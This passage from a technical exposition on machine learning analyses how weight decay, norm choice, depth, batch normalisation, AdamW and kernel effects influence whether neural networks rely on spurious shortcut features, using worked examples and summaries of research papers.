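All three solutions misclassify new exceptions, and the L1 solution does so by the widest margin. If the core feature had scale 2 and the spurious feature scale 1, the L1 solution would put no weight on the spurious feature, while the other two would still put some on it. So L1 removes the feature with the smaller scale, whether or not it is spurious.

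The choice of norm also changes the penalty for memorising, sometimes by more than it changes the penalty for using the features. In the earlier worked example, with a core scale of 1, a spurious scale of 10 and noise of squared length 1,000, the shortcut had the smaller L2 penalty up to about 248 exceptions. Suppose the noise consists of 1,000 inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$. Each unit of weight on a noise input adds at most 1 to an exception's margin, so the increase of 2 needed to memorise an exception adds at least 2 to the L1 penalty. The core solution has an L1 penalty of only 1, so it has the smaller penalty even with a single exception.

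Under the maximum norm, memorising adds almost nothing to the size of the solution. A weight of 0.002 on every noise input raises the margin by 2, and the largest weight in the shortcut solution is still the 0.1 on the spurious feature. Even if the weights for different exceptions never cancelled, it would take 500 exceptions for a noise weight to reach the 1 required on the core feature.

These figures depend on how the noise is spread. If each example's noise sat on one private input of size $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$, memorising an example would add only 0.06 to the L1 penalty, and the break-even point would be about 14 exceptions, still far below 248. An L1 penalty favours the core solution when the core feature occupies few inputs and the shortcut needs many more to memorise its exceptions.

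### More layers

*Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (Karpel, Evron and colleagues, 2026) slightly extends an earlier result to give the general formula. In a diagonal network with $h$ layers, the smallest sum of squared parameters that produces a weight $w$ is $h\,|w|^{2/h}$. Doubling a feature's scale halves the weight it needs, which reduces this penalty by a factor of 4 with one layer, 2 with two and about 1.6 with three. As $h$ grows, $|w|^{2/h}$ approaches 1 for any nonzero weight, so the penalty becomes nearly proportional to the number of inputs the model uses. That weakens the advantage of a large-scale shortcut and makes the penalty for memorising larger by comparison.

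With three or more layers, the cost is no longer convex. A solution that uses only the spurious feature and one that uses only the core feature can both be local minima, where every small change raises the penalised loss. A network that initially moves towards the shortcut may therefore stay there, even if the core solution has a smaller norm.

The selection of single features comes from the diagonal wiring, not from depth alone. In a fully connected linear network, every input feeds every hidden unit. According to *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026), the representation cost of such a network depends only on the singular values of the matrix that maps inputs to outputs, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its main directions. A network with one output has only one singular value, the L2 norm of $w$. Adding layers changes the size of the cost but not the ranking of solutions,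 so the L2 row of the table still applies.

The functions that weight decay favours depend on the network's architecture. *Representation Costs in Data Science* also covers linear convolutional networks, where weight decay favours functions that use few spatial frequencies. In such a network, detecting a regular texture across the whole image should take a smaller weight norm than detecting a small isolated mark of the same strength. Some backgrounds might therefore be detectable with a small norm, although real image networks are not linear.

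The L1 equivalence also requires a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Karpel and colleagues point out that the equivalence fails when the penalty pulls them towards their values from an earlier task, as it often does in methods for learning tasks in sequence.

### A linear shortcut against an exclusive-or

Most networks contain nonlinear units, usually ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden neuron computes $a\max(0, w\cdot x)$, with a vector $w$ of inner weights and an outer weight $a$. Multiplying $w$ and dividing $a$ by the same positive number leaves the function unchanged. By the same inequality as before, the smallest value of $\tfrac12(a^2+\|w\|^2)$ over these rescalings is $|a|\,\|w\|$. When every inner vector has length 1, the sum of $|a|\,\|w\|$ over the neurons is the L1 norm of the outer weights.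 *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* (2023) uses this form.

This allows us to compare a simple spurious feature with a more complex core feature, which is impossible with a linear model. Every input is $+1$ or $-1$. The spurious feature is the single input $x_3$. The core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the label is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they agree. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone predicts the label.

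The network can compute the spurious feature as $\max(0,x_3)-\max(0,-x_3)$. Both neurons have an inner vector of length 1 and an outer weight of size 1, so the total cost is 2. For XOR, four neurons suffice:

$$\tfrac12\big[\max(0,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,x_2-x_1)-\max(0,x_1+x_2)-\max(0,-x_1-x_2)\big].$$

If $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, the first neuron outputs $2$ and the others output zero, so their weighted sum is $+1$. Each inner vector has length $\sqrt2$ and each outer weight has size $\tfrac12$, so the penalty is $4\times\tfrac12\times\sqrt2\approx 2.83$.

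The core feature thus incurs a weight-decay penalty about 41% larger solely because it is more complex, since it is perfectly reliable and its inputs have the same scale as the spurious feature's. Suppose we add 10,000 noise inputs of $\pm1$, which gives each example a noise vector of length 100. A neuron pointing along one exception's noise can raise that exception's margin by 2 while adding only $2/100 = 0.02$ to the penalty. The gap between the two features' penalties is 0.83, so the shortcut still has the lower total penalty with up to about 41 exceptions, or more if several exceptions can share a neuron.

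Extra linear layers before the ReLUs would probably widen the gap, because the spurious feature depends on one input direction and XOR depends on two. Such layers bias a network towards functions that depend on few directions, as the title of *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* indicates.

### The same shortcut without weight decay

A network may learn the feature that needs a smaller weight norm for reasons unrelated to that norm. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed the same pair of features in a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Their update has no weight-decay term. Each step also uses fresh examples, so memorising an exception doesn't help in later steps.

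They proved that the network still learns the shortcut. As the number of inputs $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that match the shortcut and 0% on exceptions. This happens even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature. The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so it applies to an extreme correlation.

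The proof follows the weights through training. At the start, the correlation with the label directly pushes the weights on $x_3$, while the push on the weights for XOR is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Both sets of weights then grow exponentially, but the spurious feature has a large head start. Once it gives the matching examples large margins, their gradients become very small, and the network loses its main signal for learning XOR. The exceptions still have a high loss, but there are too few of them to replace that signal.

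When the share of exceptions stays constant, the outcome can be different. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, XOR eventually overtook the spurious feature if exceptions were common enough. Some neurons then handled XOR and others the spurious feature, which the network never fully dropped. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive a growth rate for the XOR weights of

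$$2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

where $q$ is the share of exceptions. This is 0.28 at 5% exceptions and 0.09 at 1%, so XOR takes about three times as long to catch up in the second case.

Weight decay would slow the growth of both features, which hurts the slower one more. But it would also keep the margins on matching examples smaller, which would leave larger gradients for learning XOR. We can't tell from the theorem which effect would be larger.

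Depth and nonlinearity increased reliance on shortcuts in experiments that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues reported in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024). They built datasets with two features and varied each feature's scale and how well it predicted the label. They compared each model's reliance on the spurious feature with that of the statistically optimal classifier, since some reliance can be justified when both features are noisy. In one setting, the core feature was right 90% of the time, the spurious feature was right 85% of the time, and the spurious feature's scale was 64 times larger. Excess reliance on the spurious feature rose with the number of layers, and networks with ReLU units relied on it more than linear networks, which were nearly unbiased.

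The result for linear models is consistent with the importance of scale in the earlier norm comparison, because these models could not fit all the labels. The datasets had 3,200 examples and no private noise to memorise, and the two classes overlapped. Without a penalty, a linear model then has a finite best solution, and rescaling a feature only rescales that feature's weight. The minimum-norm argument applies once a model can fit all the labels, as a large nonlinear network often can. The experiments do not separate the minimum-norm effect from the effects of training speed.

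### Normalisation removes much of the cost

Most image networks use batch normalisation. For each channel, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. If all the weights feeding the channel are halved, its values, mean and standard deviation halve too, and the division cancels the change, apart from a slight error due to a tiny constant in the denominator. The network therefore computes almost the same function whether these weights are multiplied by 1/2, 1/10 or 1/1000.

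The representation cost of these weights is then practically zero for every function, so the L2 penalty no longer favours small-norm features through them. Shrinking the weights still changes the speed of learning. Let $r$ be the norm of the weights that feed a normalised layer, and $g$ the length of their gradient when $r=1$. Because scaling the weights does not affect the function, the gradient at norm $r$ has length $g/r$. With learning rate $\eta$, a gradient step therefore has length $\eta g/r$ and turns the direction of the weights by about $\eta g/r^2$. The effective learning rate is $\eta/r^2$, so halving the norm quadruples it.

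Weight decay and the gradient eventually balance. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, since moving along them changes nothing, so each step increases $r^2$ by $\eta^2g^2/r^2$. Decay reduces it by about $2\eta\lambda r^2$. If $g$ stays roughly constant, the two are equal when

$$\frac{\eta}{r^2}=\frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{g}.$$

In this simplified calculation, making the penalty four times as strong doubles the effective learning rate and has no other lasting effect.

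D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet with many combinations of learning rate and penalty, and found a similar dependence on the product $\eta\lambda$. Test error was lowest along a curve where the product was about constant. Their explanation also covers networks without exact scale invariance. Weight decay stops the training loss from falling to nearly zero, so the gradients from different batches keep differing. They conjecture that this noise, at a large learning rate, moves training towards solutions whose outputs change little when the weights change. Their experiments support the conjecture, but again only for average accuracy.

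The norm comparison still partly applies in the last layer, which usually has no normalisation after it. There the L2 penalty for using a feature depends on the feature's scale in the network's internal channels. Suppose each channel carries one feature at $+1$ or $-1$, with 100 channels for the background and 25 for the bird. Spreading weight evenly over the channels makes the background act like a single feature of scale $\sqrt{100}=10$ and the bird like one of scale $\sqrt{25}=5$. In this simple case, a feature carried by more channels needs a smaller weight norm to produce the same output, and the earlier layers determine how many channels carry it.

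### AdamW limits the largest weight

With Adam, the size of each weight's step depends little on the size of its gradient. If the gradient keeps the same sign and there is no noise, each step moves the weight by about $\eta$. AdamW also subtracts $\eta\lambda w$ at each step. These two changes cancel when $|w| = 1/\lambda$, so no weight can keep growing beyond that size, however large its gradient.

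Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, turned this observation into a theorem. If AdamW uses the whole training set at every step and its weights converge, they converge to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for

$$\min_w L(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|w_i|\le\frac1\lambda.$$

For a convex loss, such a point is a true minimum. The theorem requires a learning rate that never increases but whose sum over all steps is infinite. It also requires that old values lose weight in Adam's running average of the gradient at least as fast as in its running average of the squared gradient. Xie and Li give a counterexample in which this second condition fails. The proof first treats a simpler method that uses only the sign of each gradient, then shows that AdamW eventually behaves like it.

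Unlike a penalty, a constraint adds nothing to the loss for weights inside the limit. If some weights below $1/\lambda$ already minimise the loss, the theorem gives no reason to expect smaller ones. On data that a linear model can separate, however, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the limit does matter. When $\lambda$ is small, the weights with the largest minimum margin for a given maximum norm have the lowest loss. This solution, shown in the last row of the table, gives both features equal weight.

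Adding a second layer changes the solution under L2 but not under AdamW's constraint, so with AdamW it does not restore the selection of a single feature. In a diagonal network with $w=uv$, the minimum of $\max(|u|,|v|)$ is $\sqrt{|w|}$. Ranking solutions by their largest $\sqrt{|w_i|}$ gives the same order as ranking them by their largest $|w_i|$, so the maximum-norm row applies to both one and two layers.

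Whether this helps against shortcuts depends on the data. A small-scale core feature contributes more of the margin under the maximum norm than under L2, but memorising spread-out noise also adds very little to the maximum norm. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), two-layer ReLU networks trained on synthetic clustered data learned a linear predictor with gradient descent and a nonlinear one, closer to the best possible, with Adam. Networks trained with Adam were also more robust to spurious features in the paper's experiments. The paper leaves the effect of weight decay, and so of AdamW, to future work.

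Training may also stop long before the constraint has any influence. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the limit is 100. A weight that starts near zero and moves in the same direction at every step reaches only about 9.5 after 10,000 steps. Real training uses small batches, and their noisy gradients often change sign, so most weights will be much smaller.

### A shortcut preference that does not depend on the margin

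All these comparisons assume that training favours small weights or, equivalently, large margins. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes a case in which controlling the margin does not remove the shortcut. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Its eigenfunctions are output patterns that the network learns independently of each other, and it learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

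They studied linear networks on data that forms clusters, where most examples belong to clusters with the spurious feature. The eigenfunctions associated with large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. These directions also keep more influence after training. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, training with squared error gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

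$$\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma^2$ the variance within clusters, here taken to be the same for all of them.

Suppose two classes of equal size each have 5% exceptions, so each matching cluster holds 47.5% of the data and each cluster of exceptions holds 2.5%, and all the centres have length 1. With $\sigma^2=1$, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of about 13. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, they are 0.98 and 0.71, a ratio of 1.4. The imbalance occurs only when the clusters are unequal in size and there is variation within them. This explains why Hermann and colleagues, who assumed very little variation in their kernel analysis, found no such bias in linear networks.

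Lim and colleagues then added a penalty on the square of the network's output, one of the methods that Puli and colleagues used to discourage large margins. If the original loss is squared error, the penalty scales all the weights down together and does not move the decision boundary. If the original loss is cross-entropy, a very strong penalty moves the boundary to the one that squared error gives. That boundary already relies on the shortcut, so the preference for large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning.

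The result is only limited evidence against the norm comparison. The penalty acts on outputs, not weights, and the analysis assumes unlimited data, so there are no individual examples to memorise. With noisy clusters, as in the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues, even the best predictor for the training distribution uses the spurious feature. The norm comparison concerns the choice among solutions that all fit the training data, whereas here the objective has a single best function, which includes the shortcut.

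The experiments on image networks are less conclusive. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 on Waterbirds and CelebA with a weight decay of 0.0001. On both datasets, the kernel aligned better with a "shortcut label" than with the true label, which suggests the shortcut was easier to learn. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, so the close match between those labels and the predictions is not independent evidence. They also did not vary the weight decay.

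## Can weight decay make a network rely on a shortcut more?

A penalty on large weights can make a model rely on a spurious feature it would not otherwise use. The effect occurs even in ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) with only two weights.

### Two correlated features

Suppose the label equals the core feature $x$ exactly, and the spurious feature $s$ has a correlation of $\alpha = 0.9$ with it. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. If each is $+1$ on half the examples and $-1$ on the rest, a correlation of 0.9 means that they agree on 95% of examples, the same share as in Waterbirds. Ridge regression minimises

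$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x - w_{\text{core}}\,x - w_{\text{sp}}\,s)^2\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{sp}}^2\big).$$

With unlimited training data, setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$(1+\lambda)\,w_{\text{core}} + \alpha\,w_{\text{sp}} = 1, \qquad \alpha\,w_{\text{core}} + (1+\lambda)\,w_{\text{sp}} = \alpha,$$

and the solution is

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1+\lambda-\alpha^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2}, \qquad w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2}.$$

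| Penalty strength λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.310 |
| 0.44 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.756 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.883 |

Without a penalty, the model gives the spurious feature zero weight, because the core feature already predicts the label perfectly. As the penalty $\lambda$ increases, the spurious weight rises to a peak of about 0.31 at $\lambda = \sqrt{1-\alpha^2} \approx 0.44$. Beyond that, it falls because all the weights are shrinking, but its ratio to the core weight keeps rising towards 0.9.

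Adding and subtracting the two equations shows why:

$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\alpha+\lambda}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha+\lambda}.$$

The core and spurious features almost always agree, so most examples constrain only the sum of their weights, and only the few where the features disagree constrain the difference. A penalty of 0.1 therefore lowers the sum by 5% but halves the difference, which moves weight from the core feature to the spurious one. Splitting the weight lowers the penalty because two weights of 0.5 have half the squared norm of a single weight of 1, and they give the same prediction whenever the features agree.

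Here only one solution fits the training data, and it uses only the core feature. The penalty pulls the model away from that solution, which makes it start to use the spurious feature. The minimum-norm shortcuts described earlier arise differently, when many solutions fit the data and the one with the smallest norm memorises the exceptions.

In this example the core weight always stays larger, so the model still gets the sign right on exceptions. A larger spurious feature can change that. If the spurious feature has scale $B$, its contribution to the output relative to the core feature's is

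$$\frac{\alpha B^2\lambda}{B^2(1-\alpha^2)+\lambda}.$$

At $B = 2$, this ratio passes 1 at a penalty of about 0.29, and above that the model gets exceptions wrong. As the penalty grows, the ratio approaches $\alpha B^2 = 3.6$. A very strong penalty makes each weight proportional to its feature's covariance with the label, even if another feature already supplies the same information. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights gives weights in the same proportions, so a very strong penalty makes the model rely on the same features as it does very early in training.

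### Measuring reliance with many inputs

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) extended this analysis to models with many inputs. In their setting, each example has $d$ core inputs and $d$ spurious inputs, and the label $g$ is a linear function of the core inputs plus random noise.

To measure reliance on the spurious inputs, they imagine taking a picture of a boat on blue water and replacing the boat with a randomly chosen object, such as a truck. If the model's output still goes with the label of the original picture, only the background can be responsible. Their measure is the covariance

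$$\mathcal{C} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x, s),\, g\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $s$ the original background, $g$ the original label and $\tilde x$ the new object. In the two-feature example, $\mathcal{C}$ equals $\alpha\,w_{\text{sp}}$, so it peaks at 0.28.

A high $\mathcal{C}$ also guarantees errors on new combinations of object and background. Suppose the outputs on such combinations and the labels both have mean 0 and variance 1. The new object and the old label are independent, so the squares of the output's correlations with them sum to at most 1. The mean squared error on the new combinations is therefore at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-\mathcal{C}^2}$, which is about 0.27 when $\mathcal{C} = 0.5$.

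If there are at least as many training examples as inputs, the average $\mathcal{C}$ of unpenalised regression is exactly zero. Its weights are the true weights plus an error caused by the label noise, and that error averages to zero. $\mathcal{C}$ can differ from zero in a single training run, but Bombari and Mondelli prove that it is very likely to be small when $d$ is large and there are far more examples than inputs.

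Their Theorem 1 covers positive penalties. For a large number of Gaussian inputs and a proportionate number of training examples $n$, $\mathcal{C}$ is very likely to be close to

$$\mathcal{C}^\Sigma(\lambda) = \theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_s\,\Sigma\,\theta^*.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs, $\theta^*$ holds the true weights (zero for every spurious input), and $P_s$ keeps only the spurious inputs. The expression $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\theta^*$ is the ridge solution for unlimited data with penalty $\tau$, as in the two-feature example. The formula takes the spurious part of that solution and multiplies each weight by its input's covariance with the label.

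Limited data enters only through $\tau$, which is the solution of

$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau} = \frac1n\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big).$$

This makes $\tau$ larger than $\lambda$, so the same penalty acts more strongly on a small dataset. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, $\tau$ can be up to 1.67 times $\lambda$.

### The penalty with the best test loss

The two-feature example needs no penalty, since the unpenalised model is perfect. With noisy labels and limited data, however, an unpenalised model partly fits the noise, and a small penalty improves its predictions on new data.

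Bombari and Mondelli show in Proposition 5.3 that this improvement comes with more reliance on the spurious inputs. They assume more examples than inputs, and their results on reliance also assume that the core inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the ordinary test loss first falls, and beyond some value it only rises. Reliance on the spurious inputs rises from $\lambda = 0$ up to some value. With enough data, the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Choosing the weight decay that does best on ordinary validation data would then select a model that uses the background.

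The proof can require a lot of data. If each core input has one spurious partner with a correlation of 0.9, and the label noise has variance 0.25, the proof's condition requires more than 1,000 examples per input. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have about 30 and 17 examples per input, by Bombari and Mondelli's count of the inputs. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In their simulations with 800 Gaussian inputs, a stronger penalty lowered the test loss and raised reliance on the shortcut over a range around $\lambda = 0.1$.

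At very large penalties, $\mathcal{C}$ falls again because the model's outputs shrink towards zero. This doesn't necessarily help a classifier, because its predictions depend only on the sign of the output. In the two-feature example, relative reliance on the spurious feature keeps rising as the penalty grows.

### Simple backgrounds and strong correlations

Two properties of the data affect how much reliance on the background a penalty can create. The first is how well the object predicts the background. Bombari and Mondelli measure this by the variance that remains in the spurious inputs (the background) once the core inputs (the object) are known, which is $1-\alpha^2 = 0.19$ in the two-feature example. The smaller this variance, the more easily the network can use the background in place of the object.

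The second is the simplicity of the background, which they measure with the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, the variance along the background's most variable direction. In a blue sea, many pixels vary together, so this eigenvalue is large. Like a feature carried by many channels, such a background acts as a single feature of larger scale, so simplicity in this sense is closely related to the scale $B$ in the earlier examples.

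For small penalties, they prove an upper limit on reliance that rises with both simplicity and correlation. Actual reliance need not rise with the limit, but it did in their simulations at $\lambda = 1$.

They also trained a linear regression model on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, treating the central 22-by-22-pixel square as the core part and the surrounding frame as the spurious part. Adding random noise to the frame made it less simple. The model then relied on the frame less, and its loss on ordinary test images rose because the frame had been useful for predicting the label. When the centres were shuffled among the frames, models that relied more on the frame had a higher loss. But the noise also hid some of the frame's information about the label, so the experiment does not separate the effect of simplicity from that of correlation.

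Their other image dataset, Color-MNIST, contains handwritten zeros and ones whose colour matches the digit in more than 90% of training images. Linear regression hardly used the colour when the penalty $\lambda$ was small. Its reliance on colour rose until $\lambda$ was around 10 and then declined.

### Memorising acts like a penalty

A two-layer ReLU network behaved differently on the same two image datasets. It relied substantially on the spurious feature even with almost no penalty.

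Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a random features model, a two-layer network that keeps its random hidden weights fixed and trains only the output weights. When the model has many more hidden units than training examples, its predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original inputs, with penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda.$$

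Here $p$ is the number of hidden units, and $\mu_1^2$ and $\tilde\mu^2$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. The first term does not contain $\lambda$, so a model trained without a penalty behaves as if it had been trained with one.

This extra penalty comes from memorising. In the proof, the nonlinear part of the hidden layer makes each training example more similar to itself without making it more similar to the others. Every example therefore gets its own private direction, like the noise vectors in the earlier worked example. Let $r_i$ be the error that the ordinary features leave on example $i$, and $D$ the squared length of each private direction. Correcting that error adds $r_i^2/D$ to the squared norm. The minimum-norm solution that fits every label then minimises

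$$\|w\|^2 + \frac1D\sum_i r_i^2,$$

where $w$ holds the weights on the ordinary features. Multiplying this by $D/n$ gives the ridge objective with $\lambda = D/n$. The longer the private directions, the less norm memorising takes, and the more strongly the model behaves as if it had a penalty on the ordinary features. This holds for regression, where the model must match each label exactly, rather than for classification with a margin of at least 1.

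In simulations with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, a tanh activation function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious inputs even at $\lambda = 0$. With a nearly linear activation function, the effective penalty was about 0.005 and the model hardly relied on those inputs.

The second term in the formula shrinks as the number of hidden units grows, so the same $\lambda$ has less effect in a wider model. The theorem doesn't cover networks that also train their hidden weights. The evidence for those comes from the two-layer ReLU network, which showed the same general pattern.

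### A fixed budget of norm

Puli and colleagues tested an L2 penalty on a classification problem. They kept the design of their unpenalised experiment but raised the number of inputs from 300 to 800. The core feature had a scale of 1 and the spurious feature a scale of 10, and the spurious feature matched the label in 90% of training examples but 10% of test examples. A model that used only the spurious feature would therefore score 10% on the test set, while one that used only the core feature would score 100%.

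They applied the penalty as weight decay in AdamW. A coefficient of $10^{-8}$ gave a test accuracy of about 50%, higher than without a penalty. Smaller coefficients made little difference, and larger ones gave worse accuracy than no penalty. They don't report the accuracies for the larger coefficients.

Their intuitive explanation is that, with a fixed budget of norm, the model gets a lower loss from the shortcut and some memorising than from the core feature. For example, putting a budget of 0.1 entirely on the core feature gives every example a margin of 0.1 and an average logistic loss of 0.64. Putting it all on the spurious feature gives 90% of examples a margin of 1 and the rest a margin of $-1$, for an average loss of 0.41. In a comparison of the two features alone, the shortcut gives the lower loss until the budget reaches about 0.96. Beyond that, the core feature makes up for its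 smaller scale by being right on every example.

A tight limit on the weight norm therefore leads the model to misclassify the examples where the shortcut fails, as the strongly penalised network did on Waterbirds when trained to minimise average loss. This argument assumes an L2 penalty, but AdamW's limit on the largest weight should have a similar effect, because the spurious feature gives ten times as much margin for the same weight.

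The improvement at $10^{-8}$ is harder to explain. With a learning rate of at most 1, AdamW's decay would shrink a weight by no more than about 0.1% over 100,000 steps. A change this small is unlikely to have raised the accuracy directly.

### When only a few images contain the pattern

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) ran experiments in which weight decay made networks rely less on a shortcut, reported in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They added an artificial pattern, such as a small square in one corner, to a few training images of one class. They did this with MNIST, Fashion (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, each of which has at least 50,000 training images. For some patterns, one to three altered images were enough for the network to associate the pattern with the class.

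They measured this with a spurious score, the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the class by more than a threshold (0.1 for ten classes). Across seven patterns, the average score correlated with how much the pattern changed the image, with coefficients between 0.84 and 0.98. This fits the earlier account, in which a larger feature needs less weight.

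Yang and colleagues then varied the strength of weight decay and averaged the results over networks trained with 1 to 100 altered images. With a suitable strength, the spurious score fell and accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. Accuracy also rose on images from other classes that had the pattern added. Simply shrinking all the outputs could lower the spurious score but couldn't improve accuracy, so the networks' relative reliance on the pattern must have fallen. No strength of weight decay removed the association completely.

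The main difference from Waterbirds is that almost no training image contains the pattern. Even with 100 altered images, the pattern appears in no more than 2% of the images in its class, so the network has to learn the core feature to classify the rest. Using the pattern reduces the loss on only a few examples, and that reduction may be too small to offset the penalty for a larger weight norm.

The linear model in the same paper shows how the effect can reverse. In this model, a share $\gamma$ of the examples in one class contains the pattern. The weight coefficient on the pattern, divided by the coefficient on the core feature, is

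$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}+\lambda}{v_{\text{sp}}+\lambda}, \qquad v_{\text{sp}} = \sigma^2_{\text{sp}} + \frac{\gamma}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\|x_{\text{sp}}\|^2,$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{sp}}$ are the noise variances of the two features and $\|x_{\text{sp}}\|$ is the size of the pattern. The quantity $v_{\text{sp}}$ is the spurious feature's total variance within a class, averaged over the two classes. It includes the variation that arises because only some examples contain the pattern.

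Without a penalty, regression gives less weight to a feature that varies more within each class. With a very strong penalty, this variation no longer matters, and the weight depends only on the feature's covariance with the label. A penalty therefore lowers relative reliance on the spurious feature if the core feature varies more within a class than the spurious feature does, and raises it if the core feature varies less.

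One of the paper's numerical examples uses $\|x_{\text{sp}}\|^2 = 5$, $\sigma^2_{\text{core}} = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{sp}} = 0.1$. Going from no penalty to a very strong one cuts the ratio to a quarter of its original value if 1% of the class contains the pattern, but raises it by 45% if half of the class does. The effect switches from a decrease to an increase when the share reaches 20%.

The same rule explains the ridge example at the start of the section. There the core feature equals the label and doesn't vary within a class, so any penalty shifts relative weight towards the spurious feature.

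### When the penalty leaves out the core feature

A penalty can also remove a shortcut if it applies to the spurious feature but not the core feature. If the ridge example penalised only $w_{\text{sp}}$, the best solution at every penalty strength would have a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one.

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested penalties of this kind. They divided the inputs into known concepts, which experts know affect the label, and other inputs, which could be core or spurious. Their L1 and L2 penalties applied only to the other inputs, whereas ordinary weight decay doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

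In their synthetic data, the label was a linear combination of two known and two unknown core features. They added one shortcut that was correlated with these features in training but random in testing, and trained linear models with a penalty strength of 0.001. The results depended on how they built the shortcut:

- When it was correlated only with the known concepts, all the penalties worked, including L2. The model could get the same information from the known concepts without any penalty.
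- When it was also correlated with the unknown core features, the L2 penalty spread weight over those features and the shortcut. Hong and colleagues report that the model then depended more on the shortcut, which they measured by how much the output changed when they varied the shortcut at random.
- When it was the label plus some noise, the L2 penalty failed again.

One other method, which penalises each input in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect on the label, worked in all three cases. In the synthetic experiments, however, Hong and colleagues set this effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so they had already specified which input to suppress.

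The paper also contains a proposition that an L2 penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut, but the ridge example contradicts it. The proof shows that a penalty shrinks certain combinations of the weights, and then treats these combinations as the individual weights. In the ridge example, the combinations are the sum and the difference of the two weights. Both shrink, but the difference shrinks faster at first, so the weight on the shortcut grows.

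Even the favourable case failed when Hong and colleagues replaced the linear model with a small neural network and applied the penalties to its first layer. They suggest that depth weakens the penalty. One possible reason is that later layers can amplify a signal that the first layer has shrunk.

The results on real data varied in the same way. In a version of MNIST where colour matched the label in training and was reversed in testing, a stronger penalty greatly improved test performance. But Hong and colleagues took the known concepts from a separate network they had trained on randomly coloured digits, so the linear model had a nearly colour-free core feature that it could use without being penalised.

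On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task was to tell whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it, and the shortcut was the presence of negation words. Penalties above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut but also made the predictions worse. On hospital records, the task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care, and the researchers created ten shortcut variables from the length of stay itself. These variables were so strongly correlated with the label that they were hard to suppress with the penalties.

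## Why does training for the worst group need strong weight decay?

When training minimises the average loss, strong weight decay keeps the network from fitting the exceptions, because they contribute so little to that average. Reweighting and group DRO give small groups more influence on training. Both methods need a group label for every training example, but not for test examples.

Let $L_g(w)$ be the mean training loss in group $g$, $\hat p_g$ the group's share of the training examples and $m$ the number of groups. The three objectives are

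$$\underbrace{\sum_g \hat p_g\,L_g(w)}_{\text{average loss}}, \qquad \underbrace{\frac1m\sum_g L_g(w)}_{\text{reweighting}}, \qquad \underbrace{\max_g L_g(w)}_{\text{group DRO}}.$$

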